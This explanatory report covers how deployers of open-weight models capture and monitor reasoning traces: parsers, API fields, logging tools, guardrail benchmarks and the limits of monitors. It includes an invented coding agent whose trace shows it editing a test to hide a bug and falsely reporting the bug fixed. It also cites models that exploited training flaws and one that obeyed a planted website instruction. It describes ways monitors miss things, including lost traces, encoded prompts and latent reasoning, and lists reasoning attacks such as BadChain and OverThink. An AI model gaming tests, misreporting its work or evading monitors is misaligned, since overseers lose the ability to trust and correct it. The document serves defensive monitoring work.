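# Monitoring the reasoning traces of open-weight models: what deployers do and whether it keeps reasoning readable

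## Reasoning traces and the organisations that run open-weight models

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. In *What is a reasoning model?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann credits OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024 with introducing the concept. He calls the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 a milestone because the Chinese company DeepSeek published the kind of training recipe that earlier developers had kept secret. DeepSeek-R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its weights, the numbers set during training, and run it on their own machines.

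Organisations that run an open-weight model themselves can read its whole reasoning trace and can also pass it to a trace monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, describes such a monitor as software that reads the trace, along with other relevant information, and flags interactions that look suspicious or harmful. The surrounding system can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review.

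### What a trace adds to the answer

Take an invented case. A company asks a coding agent (a model that uses tools such as a file editor over many steps) to repair a billing program with one failing test. Before its last edit the agent writes:

> The test expects 107.50, but the function returns 107.49. Rounding goes wrong somewhere in the tax module, but I can't find where and I'm nearly out of steps. I'll change the expected value to 107.49 so the suite passes, and report the discrepancy as resolved.

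It then edits the test and gives its answer: it has resolved the rounding discrepancy, and all 212 tests pass.

The answer makes the job look finished, and its claim about the 212 tests is true, but the trace shows that the agent never found the billing error, which is still there, and planned to report it as fixed anyway. A log of the agent's actions would help a little, since it would show the edited test. But programmers often change a test for a good reason, when its expected value was wrong, and the edit looks the same either way. A reviewer who has the trace can tell whether the agent was correcting the test or hiding the error.

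Real traces are sometimes this explicit. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in their training setup, and another that wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The trace may not contain anything useful, because a model could in principle work out its answer internally and write filler before stating it. The main argument that a model can't always do this is based on the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models.

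A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, data pass once through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top, and the top layer's output determines the next token. Each layer can use only what the layers below it computed, for this token and for earlier ones. A result that emerges at the top can therefore get back to the bottom only if the model outputs it as text, which becomes input for the next pass.

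If a problem takes 300 steps, each depending on the one before, and each of a model's 100 layers completes one step (a generous assumption), a single pass through the model ends with 200 steps left. The model can continue from there only if it writes down its progress. Korbak and colleagues call this text a form of working memory. They conclude that a transformer must use it for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it contains.

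The first half of that conclusion follows from the architecture. The second depends on a habit of using words in their ordinary sense, which models pick up from pretraining on human writing. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct final answers, however the model reached them) could erode this habit. Even if both halves hold, only some of the relevant reasoning has to appear in the text, so the incriminating part may still be missing.

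Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified the argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between two points that a person could interpret, such as two tokens of text. To measure it, they break the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers each and count how many have to happen one after another. For instance, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, because separate pairs can be added at the same time.

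Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tighten the definition and give an approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, internal vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total, so depth depends mostly on the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues find no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. The measure deliberately excludes legibility because they wanted a number that developers could calculate before training starts. It therefore stays the same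 even if a trace turns to gibberish during training.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a trace might reveal misbehaviour. The model may be unable to do the task without writing its reasoning down (necessity), or it may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to (propensity).

The billing agent is a case of propensity. Changing one number in a test file takes little serial reasoning, and a capable model could make the change without mentioning it. The same is probably true of much of what would worry an ordinary business, such as an agent obeying an instruction planted in a web page. Necessity matters more for elaborate schemes, such as secretly copying the model's own weights to an outside server. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes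 that monitoring works best against harms that need complex reasoning and will miss harms that don't.

So a company that monitors its coding agents relies mostly on propensity, the weaker of the two reasons monitoring can work. It is hard to say how much weaker, because Korbak and colleagues could not tell what share of the successes they list came from necessity and what share from propensity. They note that propensity could fade if, for example, a developer penalises long traces in training.

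### Readable, faithful, monitorable

Readability, faithfulness and monitorability are different properties of a reasoning trace, though people often use the words interchangeably. A trace is readable if a person or another model can understand it as ordinary language. It is faithful if it sets out the reasoning that produced the answer. Its monitorability is how well a monitor can use it to predict the model's relevant behaviour.

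A second invented case shows that a readable trace can leave out something that influenced the decision. A purchasing agent has to choose between two suppliers, and one of the files it has opened contains a stray note that the finance director likes Supplier B. The trace compares prices, delivery times and warranties in clear English and favours B, without mentioning the note. When the company runs the agent again with only the note removed, the agent picks A.

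The first trace is perfectly readable. It is also unfaithful, since the note decided the matter and the trace never mentions it. Whether it is monitorable depends on what the monitor is looking for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the property relative to a condition: a trace is monitorable for that condition if someone with the prompt and the trace can work out whether the condition holds of the final response. For "is the agent about to order from B?" this trace is fine. For "did something irrelevant sway the choice?" it is close to useless, and a monitor that reports nothing wrong has given false comfort. (Researchers turn such questions into monitorability scores by putting them to a classifier over many traces.)

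A model might also use its tokens as a private code, so that the text carries the computation but nobody can understand it. Korbak and colleagues raise this as a possibility that would defeat most monitoring. Monitoring therefore generally requires readable reasoning, but readability is far from sufficient.

### Looped transformers and latent reasoning

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that stays in a model's internal numerical states and never becomes text. Every transformer does some of it during each pass through its layers, and some newer designs do more.

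A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer model runs its middle two layers three times. The data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which makes eight layer applications from four layers' worth of weights. This matches an ordinary eight-layer model in depth. According to the Russian news report *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from November 2026, has the same structure with a block of six layers in place of each single layer, so its 24 layers give 48 layer applications.

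Repeating a model's layers adds computation without adding weights to store, but a model with fewer distinct weights has less room for knowledge, as The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* explains. In the experiment it covers, a 12-layer model that could repeat its layers up to three times beat a conventional 36-layer model by 6.4 percent on mathematics benchmarks, but the repetition barely helped with questions about everyday situations. The 12-layer model was a small research model of about 200 million parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

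A looped model still writes a reasoning trace. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that looping adds computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and will most likely shorten the trace because the model needs fewer written steps. He adds that a bigger conventional model would have the same effect. Looping is a concern mainly because it could take this effect further, since a developer can add loops much more easily than real layers.

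A more radical design uses no text during reasoning. The model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so its opaque depth grows with every reasoning step. If the hypothetical 60-layer model above took 1,000 such steps, its opaque depth would rise from 5,160 to roughly 5.2 million. The argument from necessity no longer applies to this design, because the model doesn't need text as its working memory.

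### Who can see the trace, and who can change it

The releaser of an open-weight model trains it and publishes the weights. An enterprise uses the model for its own business, either on its own servers or through a hosting provider, a company that runs the model and sells access through an API (an interface that lets one program call another over a network). The enterprise often uses the model through an agent framework, software that lets the model call tools and manages the input it receives at each step. Enterprises, framework builders and hosting providers all count as deployers here because they run or build on a model that someone else trained.

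One firm can hold more than one of these roles. Hugging Face distributes Inkling, an open model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and also offers one-click deployment of a smaller version on its own hosting service (*Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, 2026).

The table sets out what each party can see and change, given where the software runs. In practice, each party may do much less.

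| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser | Traces from its own training, tests and hosted services; none from copies that others run | The architecture, the training and the format of the trace, in each new release |
| Enterprise that runs the weights itself | Every trace | Prompts, settings, serving software and logs; also the weights, by training them further |
| Enterprise that rents access | Whatever the hosting provider returns | Prompts, its own logs and the settings the provider exposes |
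| Framework builder | Usually nothing from its users' systems, unless it also sells a hosted service | Whether the framework keeps, drops or returns the trace by default |
| Hosting provider | Every trace its servers produce, within its privacy terms | The serving software, any filters and what the API returns |

Releasers have the most control over whether traces stay readable, but they see almost none of the traces produced when others run their models. Deployers see those traces but have little influence over how the next model will reason.

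With closed models, one company holds most of these positions. The developer keeps the weights, runs the model and decides how much of the trace to return with the answer. Customers usually don't get the raw text. Bergmann notes that some reasoning models show their traces, some only summarise them and others hide them entirely. Customers without the raw trace can monitor any summary they get, or the agent's actions, but have to trust the developer to monitor the rest.

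Commercial secrecy is one obvious motive for this, but there is also a safety argument. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish raw traces, arguing that public exposure would push them to train the traces to look nice, which would make the traces weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger and make no recommendation either way. Organisations that release open-weight models cannot hide the traces, so if the argument is right, they face this pressure in full.

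### Three uses of a trace

Deployers that say they "use" reasoning traces may mean different things. They may be looking for misbehaviour, with a monitor that reads traces as they arrive or soon after. This use has the strictest requirements, because the trace must be readable and contain the facts that reveal the misbehaviour.

Organisations may read traces for debugging. An engineer whose agent keeps failing opens a few to find out whether the model misread the task or a tool returned bad output. Korbak and colleagues describe researchers doing this with evaluations, where traces helped them notice when a test was not measuring what it should. Debugging requires readable text only occasionally, usually after somebody has noticed a problem. If a trace omits the decisive reason, the engineer can try something else, but a monitor misses the case.

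An organisation may also use the reasoning only to let the model continue a task. When an agent calls a tool and waits for the result, the software can return the earlier reasoning to the model, which engineers call pass-back. No person or monitor has to read this text, so it could be in any language, or in none, as long as the model can use it.

The distinction matters when counting how many companies monitor traces, because a company may store every trace so that its agents can resume their work, or so that engineers can look things up later, without ever monitoring them. It matters just as much for incentives, since a customer who only needs pass-back would lose nothing if the next model reasoned in numbers, provided the software could carry those numbers from one step to the next.

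Two questions about open-weight models remain. The first is how many deployers run a monitor that reads traces for signs of misbehaviour, and how well it works. The second is whether a company releasing a model would keep its reasoning in readable text because deployers depend on it, even if a cheaper or more capable design were available.

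## How serving software and agent frameworks handle the trace

An open-weight model's reasoning passes through serving software (the program that loads the weights and answers requests), an API and usually an agent framework before it reaches a monitor. An observability tool may also record it for debugging, cost control or audit. Any of these can keep, alter or discard the text, which limits what the monitor can read. The common default is to return the reasoning to the developer, largely because agents work better when they get their earlier reasoning back.

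### A tool call, step by step

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight models that sort everything they write into three channels. OpenAI calls the format harmony.

| Channel | What the model writes there | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| analysis | Its reasoning, and most calls to built-in tools (a web browser and a Python interpreter) | Developers |
| commentary | Calls to the developer's own functions, and sometimes a short plan for the user | The framework, which runs the calls; end users can see the plan |
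| final | The answer | End users |

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model can call a function named `get_current_weather`. A typical setup would handle the request like this:

1. The serving software joins the instructions, the descriptions of the functions and the question into one long text, and feeds it to the model.
2. The model writes on the analysis channel that it needs to use `get_current_weather`.
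3. It then writes a message on the commentary channel, addressed to that function and containing `{"location":"San Francisco"}`. A special token at the end signals a tool call, and the serving software stops generating.
4. A parser separates the reasoning from the call, and the API returns each in its own field.
5. The agent framework runs the function, which reports sun and 20 degrees, and adds the result to the conversation.
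6. The framework sends the whole conversation back, including the reasoning from step 2. The model carries on from there and writes its answer on the final channel.

An observability tool may record any of these steps.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says to keep all analysis messages, which contain the model's reasoning, since the previous final answer while the model is still calling tools, and to drop them once it gives a new final answer. For example, if a user asks about San Francisco and then Los Angeles, the model's context for the second question includes its answer about San Francisco but not the reasoning behind it. The widely used serving program vLLM applies this rule automatically by finding the latest final answer and removing every analysis message before it, even if the developer's software sent those messages.

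A monitor that reads only the model's next input will miss any message removed from that input, even if someone has saved a copy elsewhere. Suppose the billing agent from the earlier example ran on gpt-oss, and the user replied to its false report by asking for a changelog entry. The next input would no longer include the agent's admission that it had changed the test. To catch the admission, a monitor would have to read each response as it arrived or use a log that kept them all.

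Calls to built-in tools normally go on the analysis channel along with the model's reasoning, so a system that discards that channel to save space or protect privacy could also lose the record of some actions.

### How the parser finds the reasoning

A model produces a single stream of tokens and marks off its reasoning with tags or special tokens. The parser cuts the stream at those marks, which differ between models. SGLang, another popular serving program, lists them in its documentation page *Reasoning Parser*. DeepSeek and Qwen models use a pair of "think" tags, Kimi K2 Thinking puts the same word in unusual brackets, and gpt-oss uses its channel markers. The original DeepSeek-R1 leaves out the opening tag, so its parser has to treat everything before the closing tag as reasoning.

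Whoever starts the server has to name the right parser. vLLM 0.13.0 then returns the trace in a field called `reasoning`, next to the answer in `content` (vLLM, *Reasoning Outputs*). SGLang calls the field `reasoning_content`, following DeepSeek's design for R1. A caller can also have SGLang return the reasoning and the answer as one text.

Raw reasoning can also leak into the answer by accident. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a community page on Hugging Face, warns that this can happen when coding agents connect to the serving program llama-server without the right option, and that it can stop tool calls midway. The reasoning field would then be empty for a monitor that watches it, while an end user might see all of the reasoning.

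Parsers can also label too much text as reasoning. vLLM looks for tool calls only in the answer field, so if a model forgets to close its reasoning, a later tool call can end up in the reasoning field and never run. In *qwen3.6-enhanced.jinja*, allanchan339 (2026) describes related trouble with Qwen3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Closing tags went missing, reasoning leaked into tool messages and tools stopped running. As a stopgap, the developer stripped much of the earlier reasoning from the conversation so that agents could finish their runs. One person's account can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a formatting bug, rather than safety or cost, can lead a deployer to discard traces.

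Switching reasoning off doesn't always remove the need for a parser. *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, NVIDIA's documentation for its serving software, warns that Kimi K2.7 may keep reasoning even when a request turns reasoning off. The software can separate that reasoning from the answer but can't stop the model from producing it.

When a server streams its output, fragments of the trace arrive as the model writes them. Kimi's *Thinking Models*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, specifies that the reasoning always comes before the answer. So a live monitor could in principle read the trace before the user sees any of the answer, if the monitor keeps up with the model or the application holds the answer back.

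### What the API returns

Developers have no agreed name for the reasoning field. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* lists `reasoning` and `reasoning_content` as the usual choices and recommends `reasoning`, partly for compatibility with the company's agent framework, the Agents SDK. vLLM has switched from `reasoning_content` to `reasoning`. In November 2025, MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was using `reasoning_details`.

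The trace can be lost without an error message if it arrives in a field that the client library doesn't define. OpenAI's standard Python library doesn't define `reasoning_content`, so Kimi's instructions for developers are to check whether the field exists and fetch it by name. A program that copies only the defined fields will save the answer but not the reasoning.

Enterprises that rent access can also go through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one API. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, the API returns reasoning by default whenever the model and its provider make it available. The agent framework Pydantic AI keeps the same default in its OpenRouter settings, according to its source code. If a developer sets `exclude` to true, the model still reasons but the response omits the reasoning text. However, OpenRouter's second interface,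 modelled on OpenAI's Responses API, ignores `exclude` and always returns reasoning items. A company that excluded traces for privacy reasons and later switched to this interface could start receiving them again without noticing.

OpenRouter may return a model's reasoning as readable text, a summary or encrypted data. For Claude models that support the choice, it requests a summary by default, because Anthropic's newer models otherwise return no reasoning. In Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, a reasoning block contains either readable text or what AWS's *ReasoningContentBlock* calls redacted content, which the model's provider has encrypted for safety reasons.

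Open-weight models more often return their reasoning as plain text. Cloudflare's *Inkling*, which documents access to the Thinking Machines model, includes sample responses with a block of ordinary English reasoning before each answer. Asked for 17 × 23, the model adds 340 + 51 and then checks the result twice using other methods. Encrypting this text would protect little, since the weights are public.

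### Showing traces to end users

OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss to return the raw reasoning to developers. It asks developers not to show the reasoning to end users because it may contain harmful material, as OpenAI chose not to train it to the same safety standards as the answers. The reasoning may also reveal things the developer wanted to keep private, such as the instructions given to the model.

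For chat products, OpenAI recommends showing users a short summary instead of the raw trace. A separate model reads the trace, leaves out anything harmful and writes the summary. To make this easier, OpenAI's Responses API has separate fields for the summary and the raw text.

A deployer that follows this advice runs every trace through a summariser, but the summariser is designed to keep harmful text off the screen, not to detect misbehaviour. If the billing agent writes that it will report a bug as fixed when it isn't, the summariser might output "adjusting the test and preparing a report", which is harmless to display but omits the evidence of deceit.

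MiniMax is less cautious than OpenAI and tells developers that they can display the reasoning of its M3.1-Flash model directly. The hosting provider Novita AI, in *Interleaved Thinking Supporty* (2025), presents "transparent, inspectable" reasoning as a feature of the models it serves. Some users who see the traces will spot a plan they dislike. But a long agent run can produce far more reasoning than anyone wants to read, so showing traces to users is a weak substitute for a monitor.

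### Passing reasoning back

The practice of passing reasoning back to the model has changed a good deal since DeepSeek-R1, as two changes to the code editor Zed show. Vaidya's *bedrock* made Zed strip out R1's reasoning before sending a conversation to Amazon Bedrock, because the API rejected messages that contained it. Later, König and Brandt's *Fix DeepSeek Reasoner tool-call handling and add reasoning_content support* made Zed include the reasoning when using DeepSeek's own API, which had begun to reject tool calls without it.

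DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* says that the API for its V4 models currently refuses a request if the developer's program leaves out earlier reasoning that DeepSeek requires. In its example, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it needs the date, calls a tool to get it, reasons that tomorrow is 20 April, and calls another tool for the forecast. The program sends all the earlier reasoning back at each step. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the program sends the Hangzhou reasoning again, and the model calls the forecast tool without looking up the date again. The old reasoning may not have helped, since the date was also in the saved tool results.

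Other developers have settled on different rules:

| Model | While the model is using tools | After it has answered | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Return the reasoning | Drop it | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4 | Return it, or the request fails | Keep returning it if the model used tools; otherwise the API ignores it | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Return it | Keep returning it | Kimi |
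| Kimi K2.6 | Return it | The API ignores it unless the developer asks to keep it | Kimi |
| MiniMax M3.1-Flash | Return it with the full message | Keep it in the message history | MiniMax |

Qwen3.6 removes old reasoning before each new user message by default, according to the blog AI Beat (2026), but has a setting called `preserve_thinking` that keeps it. Qwen recommends the setting for iterative development in a model card reproduced by Unsloth. In the newest Kimi models, unlike in K2.6, developers can't turn preservation off. These examples suggest a trend towards keeping reasoning for longer, although they come from only a few model makers and gpt-oss still discards old reasoning.

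An agent framework therefore needs separate logic for each family of models. Sending old reasoning is wrong for gpt-oss, but DeepSeek may reject a request without it. Xiaomi MiMo also rejects requests that omit reasoning after tool calls, according to *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*. Mistakes have been common. Willison (2025) quotes MiniMax's complaint that many applications failed to return its M2 model's reasoning, which MiniMax blamed mainly on the lack of support in OpenAI's popular Chat Completions format. Users of the code editor Cursor reported DeepSeek V4 errors caused by missing reasoning in the forum thread *Compatibility with DeepSeek model's design to return reasoning content after tool calls?*.

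When a framework drops reasoning that a model could have used, the agent may get worse at long tasks without anyone knowing why. A refused request, by contrast, is hard to miss. Strict rules therefore push framework builders to keep traces at least until a task ends, which also makes the traces easier to monitor.

Deployers who must send reasoning traces back to the model don't have to read them. DeepSeek's sample program does this with one line of code that appends the model's whole message to the conversation. The hosting provider SiliconFlow tells customers to return the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 exactly as they received it.

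With Bedrock's redacted content, the customer's program receives the reasoning as an encrypted block, which it can't read but can return with the next request so that the model can continue its task. AWS states that the encryption doesn't affect the quality of responses. OpenRouter handles encrypted reasoning in much the same way, and tells developers to return the full block without changing or rearranging it.

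Encrypted reasoning is only partly comparable to latent reasoning, because the company that holds the key can still read it as text and monitor it. If a model reasoned in vectors of numbers, the provider would have no text to decrypt.

Vectors would also take up more space than text. In the hypothetical model from the previous section, each internal vector has 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the vectors for 1,000 reasoning steps would take up about 16 megabytes, while 1,000 tokens of English take up roughly 4 kilobytes. Sending the vectors back and forth over a network would be awkward, but the server could store them and give the framework a short reference number to return instead.

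### What observability tools record

In observability tools, a "trace" is the record of a whole run. It may include every model call, tool call, timing and cost, so a vendor that advertises tracing isn't necessarily promising to save the model's reasoning. The settings below are from late 2025, and vendors change them often.

Many tools build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI define a format for a model's inputs and outputs, with a separate type for reasoning. Software that follows these conventions leaves out message content unless the deployer opts in, because it can be sensitive and very long. A deployer that keeps the defaults gets timings, model names and token counts, but no reasoning.

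Products made for debugging AI applications generally record content from the start:

| Tool | Inputs and outputs by default | How a deployer can redact them | How long the tool keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | Recorded | A masking function that runs before the data leave the application | Indefinitely, unless the deployer sets a limit |
| LangSmith (cloud version) | Recorded | Settings that hide inputs or outputs, or a custom function | 14 days, or 400 days for records on the extended plan |
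| Arize Phoenix | Recorded | Settings that hide inputs, outputs or the text of messages | Indefinitely, unless the deployer sets a limit |

Agent frameworks can also keep their own records. By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK records the content of model calls and sends it to OpenAI. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers to keep data in-house could therefore still send conversations outside through its framework.

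A logging tool can record a model's reasoning only if the software before it passes the reasoning on. LangChain, a widely used agent framework from the company behind LangSmith, has a standard connector for OpenAI-style APIs that ignores fields outside OpenAI's own specification, including `reasoning_content`. When a self-hosted DeepSeek model is called through that connector, the LangSmith record shows the prompt and the answer but no sign that the model reasoned. LangChain's dedicated DeepSeek connector keeps the field.

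Langfuse, LangSmith and Phoenix save reasoning by default if the connector includes it in the output. A deployer can't tell whether that happens from the product's name or settings page. The quickest way to find out is to run one request that requires reasoning and check whether the reasoning appears in the saved record.

### Personal data in stored traces

A reasoning trace can repeat anything the model has seen, including customer records, passwords in a configuration file and the developer's private instructions. It may also contain guesses. For example, a shopping assistant might reason that a customer is probably pregnant because she bought folic acid and unscented lotion, then recommend a product without mentioning this. That guess about her health would remain in the stored trace even though the answer reveals little.

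Reasoning traces are harder to redact than ordinary form data. A simple filter can find a card number by its pattern, but "probably pregnant" and a paraphrase of a confidential email have no fixed pattern. A language model could look for such passages, but that would send the sensitive text through another system.

Redaction can also break the agent. Bedrock attaches to readable reasoning a signature computed from all the messages in the conversation, and AWS's *ReasoningTextBlock* specifies that a request fails if the earlier messages have been changed. A deployer whose model's reasoning is signed this way therefore can't delete a customer's name from the running conversation. It needs to keep the original for the model and redact a separate copy for the log.

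Deletion then has to cover both copies, and any others in the framework's saved sessions or the hosting provider's systems. An investigator may need traces from months before anyone noticed a problem, but each extra month of storage leaves more personal data for an attacker to steal. One compromise is to run a monitor as traces arrive and keep only the cases it flags and a small random sample, though this permanently loses most of what the monitor missed.

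### Where traces get lost

A missing trace can have quite different causes, and they leave a monitor with different things to work with.

| Cause | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is off | A developer sets `enable_thinking` to false for Qwen3.6, or never switches it on for IBM's Granite 3.2 | The answer and the actions |
| The parser fails | The server has no parser, or the wrong one | The reasoning, mixed into another field |
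| The API excludes it | A developer sets OpenRouter's `exclude` to true | The answer and the actions |
| The provider changes it | The API returns a summary or encrypted data | A partial account, or nothing readable |
| The framework ignores it | A connector doesn't recognise the field | The answer and the actions, though the raw API response had the trace |
| The software strips it between turns | gpt-oss has given its final answer | Only copies saved earlier |
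| The log omits it | Content recording is off, a filter removed the text, or the storage period ended | Timings and token counts, at most |

A company that runs the weights itself can fix nearly all of these by changing its own settings, although it can't recover traces it never saved. Switching reasoning on, unlike the other fixes, makes the model slower and more expensive and may change its answers. A company that rents access to a model can fix its own framework and logs but depends on the provider for the rest.

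Token counts can help show whether a log contains the full reasoning trace. Providers charge for reasoning as output, and some report how many reasoning tokens the model used. If a record lists 3,000 reasoning tokens but its reasoning field is empty, the model wrote a trace and some software lost or withheld it. If the field holds 200 words, it probably contains a summary. An engineer could compare the counts with the fields across a whole log without reading the traces. This is best done before connecting a monitor, because a monitor that receives empty fields will report no problems.

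## Tools that read the trace and flag problems

Once a model's reasoning reaches the deployer intact, software can check it for problems. Few well-known safety products check reasoning traces. They mostly check prompts, answers and tool calls. Classifiers built for prompts and answers usually make more mistakes on traces.

### The parts of a trace monitor

A trace monitor needs text to read, a policy that defines a problem, a model that checks the text against the policy, a threshold for raising a flag, and a response to flags.

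The simplest monitor reads only the trace. That would be enough to catch the billing agent from the first section, which wrote that it would change a test to hide a rounding error. But agents also write down ideas they later reject. If the agent had written "I could change the expected value, but that would only hide the bug", a monitor that sees only the trace might flag an honest run. A monitor that also receives the agent's actions can check whether the test file changed.

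The policy can be a short piece of ordinary English. A company with coding agents might write:

> Flag the run if the agent changes a test to make it pass without showing that the test was wrong, or if it plans to report something it knows is false.

A general-purpose language model can apply this policy without special training. The alternative is a guardrail model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Many guardrail models come with a fixed list of harms, such as violence and hate speech, and have no category for a doctored test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead lets the deployer write the policy.

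Suppose the monitor scores each run from 0 to 100. It gives the billing run 90 and another run, in which the agent corrected a test that really was wrong, 60. A threshold of 50 catches the bad run but also raises a false alarm. A threshold of 80 avoids the false alarm but would miss an agent that did the same thing as in the billing run, described it more vaguely, and scored 70. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of bad cases that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but increases the false negative rate, and lowering it does the reverse.

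The right threshold depends on what the monitor does when it flags a trace. It can log the case, alert a person, interrupt the model or block the answer. Blocking by mistake stops legitimate work, while an unnecessary log entry does almost no harm, so a company might log every case that scores above 50 and block only those above 95.

### Checking during the run or afterwards

A monitor that reads the trace as the model writes it can stop a run early, which saves tokens and may prevent a harmful action. But it has to judge unfinished reasoning, and a model may write out a bad idea in one paragraph and drop it in the next. The monitor also has to keep up with the model. If the agent calls a payment tool while the monitor is still processing the previous paragraph, the payment may go through before the monitor can stop it.

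For agents, it is often better to check the trace just before the framework runs a tool call, when the agent has finished the reasoning behind the call but the call has not yet run. This adds a short delay to every call.

Checking after the task ends is simpler and usually cheaper. The monitor reads the whole run once and can compare the agent's final report with its actions. This would probably be soon enough for the billing agent, because an engineer could restore the test before anyone relied on the program. It would be too late for an agent that deletes files or sends money.

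### Harmful content in the trace

A model can work out how to fulfil a dangerous request in its trace and then refuse the request in its answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to conceal it in its reasoning, then declines to help in its answer. A filter that reads only the answer would find nothing wrong, but anyone who can see the trace has the information.

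Wu and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well guardrail models spot such cases. They took 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese from two public collections, one of harmful requests and attacks and the other of real conversations. Four small open-weight models answered them: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. This produced 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and answer. Three larger models then labelled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote and quoted the passages that justified their labels. Human annotators took over when none of the majority's quotations matched the text. Overall, 46 percent of the traces were labelled unsafe.

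The table lists F1 scores for seven of the 18 guardrail models. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe items that the model flags), and a perfect score is 100.

| Guardrail model | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Octopus 14B | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
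| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| LlamaGuard-4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

The average score is lowest on traces, but the best models lose only a few points there. WildGuard loses 27 points, so a classifier's score on prompts does not reliably predict how well it will do on reasoning.

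Six of the 18 models, including WildGuard and LlamaGuard-4, score clearly below the F1 that a program would get by labelling every trace unsafe. Such a program would have perfect recall and a precision of 46 percent, which gives an F1 of 63.

Even the best model, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, would struggle in ordinary use, where far fewer than 46 percent of traces are unsafe. On the benchmark, it missed 13.65 percent of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77 percent of the safe ones. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tasks a month and 100 of them have unsafe traces. At those rates, the model would catch 86 unsafe traces but also flag about 15,750 harmless ones, so only one alert in roughly 180 would be real. It might raise fewer false alarms in practice, because some of the benchmark's safe traces are responses to hostile prompts and are probably harder to judge than everyday business, but the number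 would have to fall a great deal before anyone could read all the alerts.

A reviewer would want to know which sentence caused the alarm. Only three families of guardrail model produced explanations for their judgments, and Wu and colleagues compared these with the passages that the labelling models had quoted. On traces, the best overlap score was 14.88 out of 100. A paraphrased explanation would score badly even if it pointed to the right passage, so the scores may understate how accurate the explanations were.

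Attackers can also disguise a request by encoding it. When the prompt was in Base64 or a simple letter-shifting cipher, F1 on traces fell to 38.85 for YuFeng-XGuard 8B and 15.25 for PolyGuard 8B.

The benchmark has some limits as a guide to choosing a monitor. Its labels come mostly from language models, which may share blind spots. The models that wrote the traces could produce at most 6,000 tokens, far fewer than a long agent run can. Wu and colleagues also did not test ReasoningShield, a classifier trained specifically on reasoning traces, so their results don't measure how much such training would help.

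The billing agent's trace contains no violence, hate or dangerous instructions, so it would probably pass all of these classifiers. Even a content filter that scored 100 on this benchmark could be useless for catching an agent that lies about its work.

### Faulty or hijacked reasoning

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for faulty reasoning. The monitor gives an ordinary language model a list of nine kinds of error and has it check each step as the target model writes it.

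To see whether these errors occur in practice, they collected 4,155 reasoning chains, and human annotators marked the faulty steps. About a quarter of the chains came from models solving maths problems normally. The rest came from four attacks:

- BadChain puts corrupted worked examples in the prompt, so that the model copies their method.
- The preemptive answer attack plants a wrong answer before the model starts reasoning.
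- OverThink adds misleading paragraphs that make the model reason for much longer than it needs to.
- Deadlock uses specially made inputs to trap the model in a loop.

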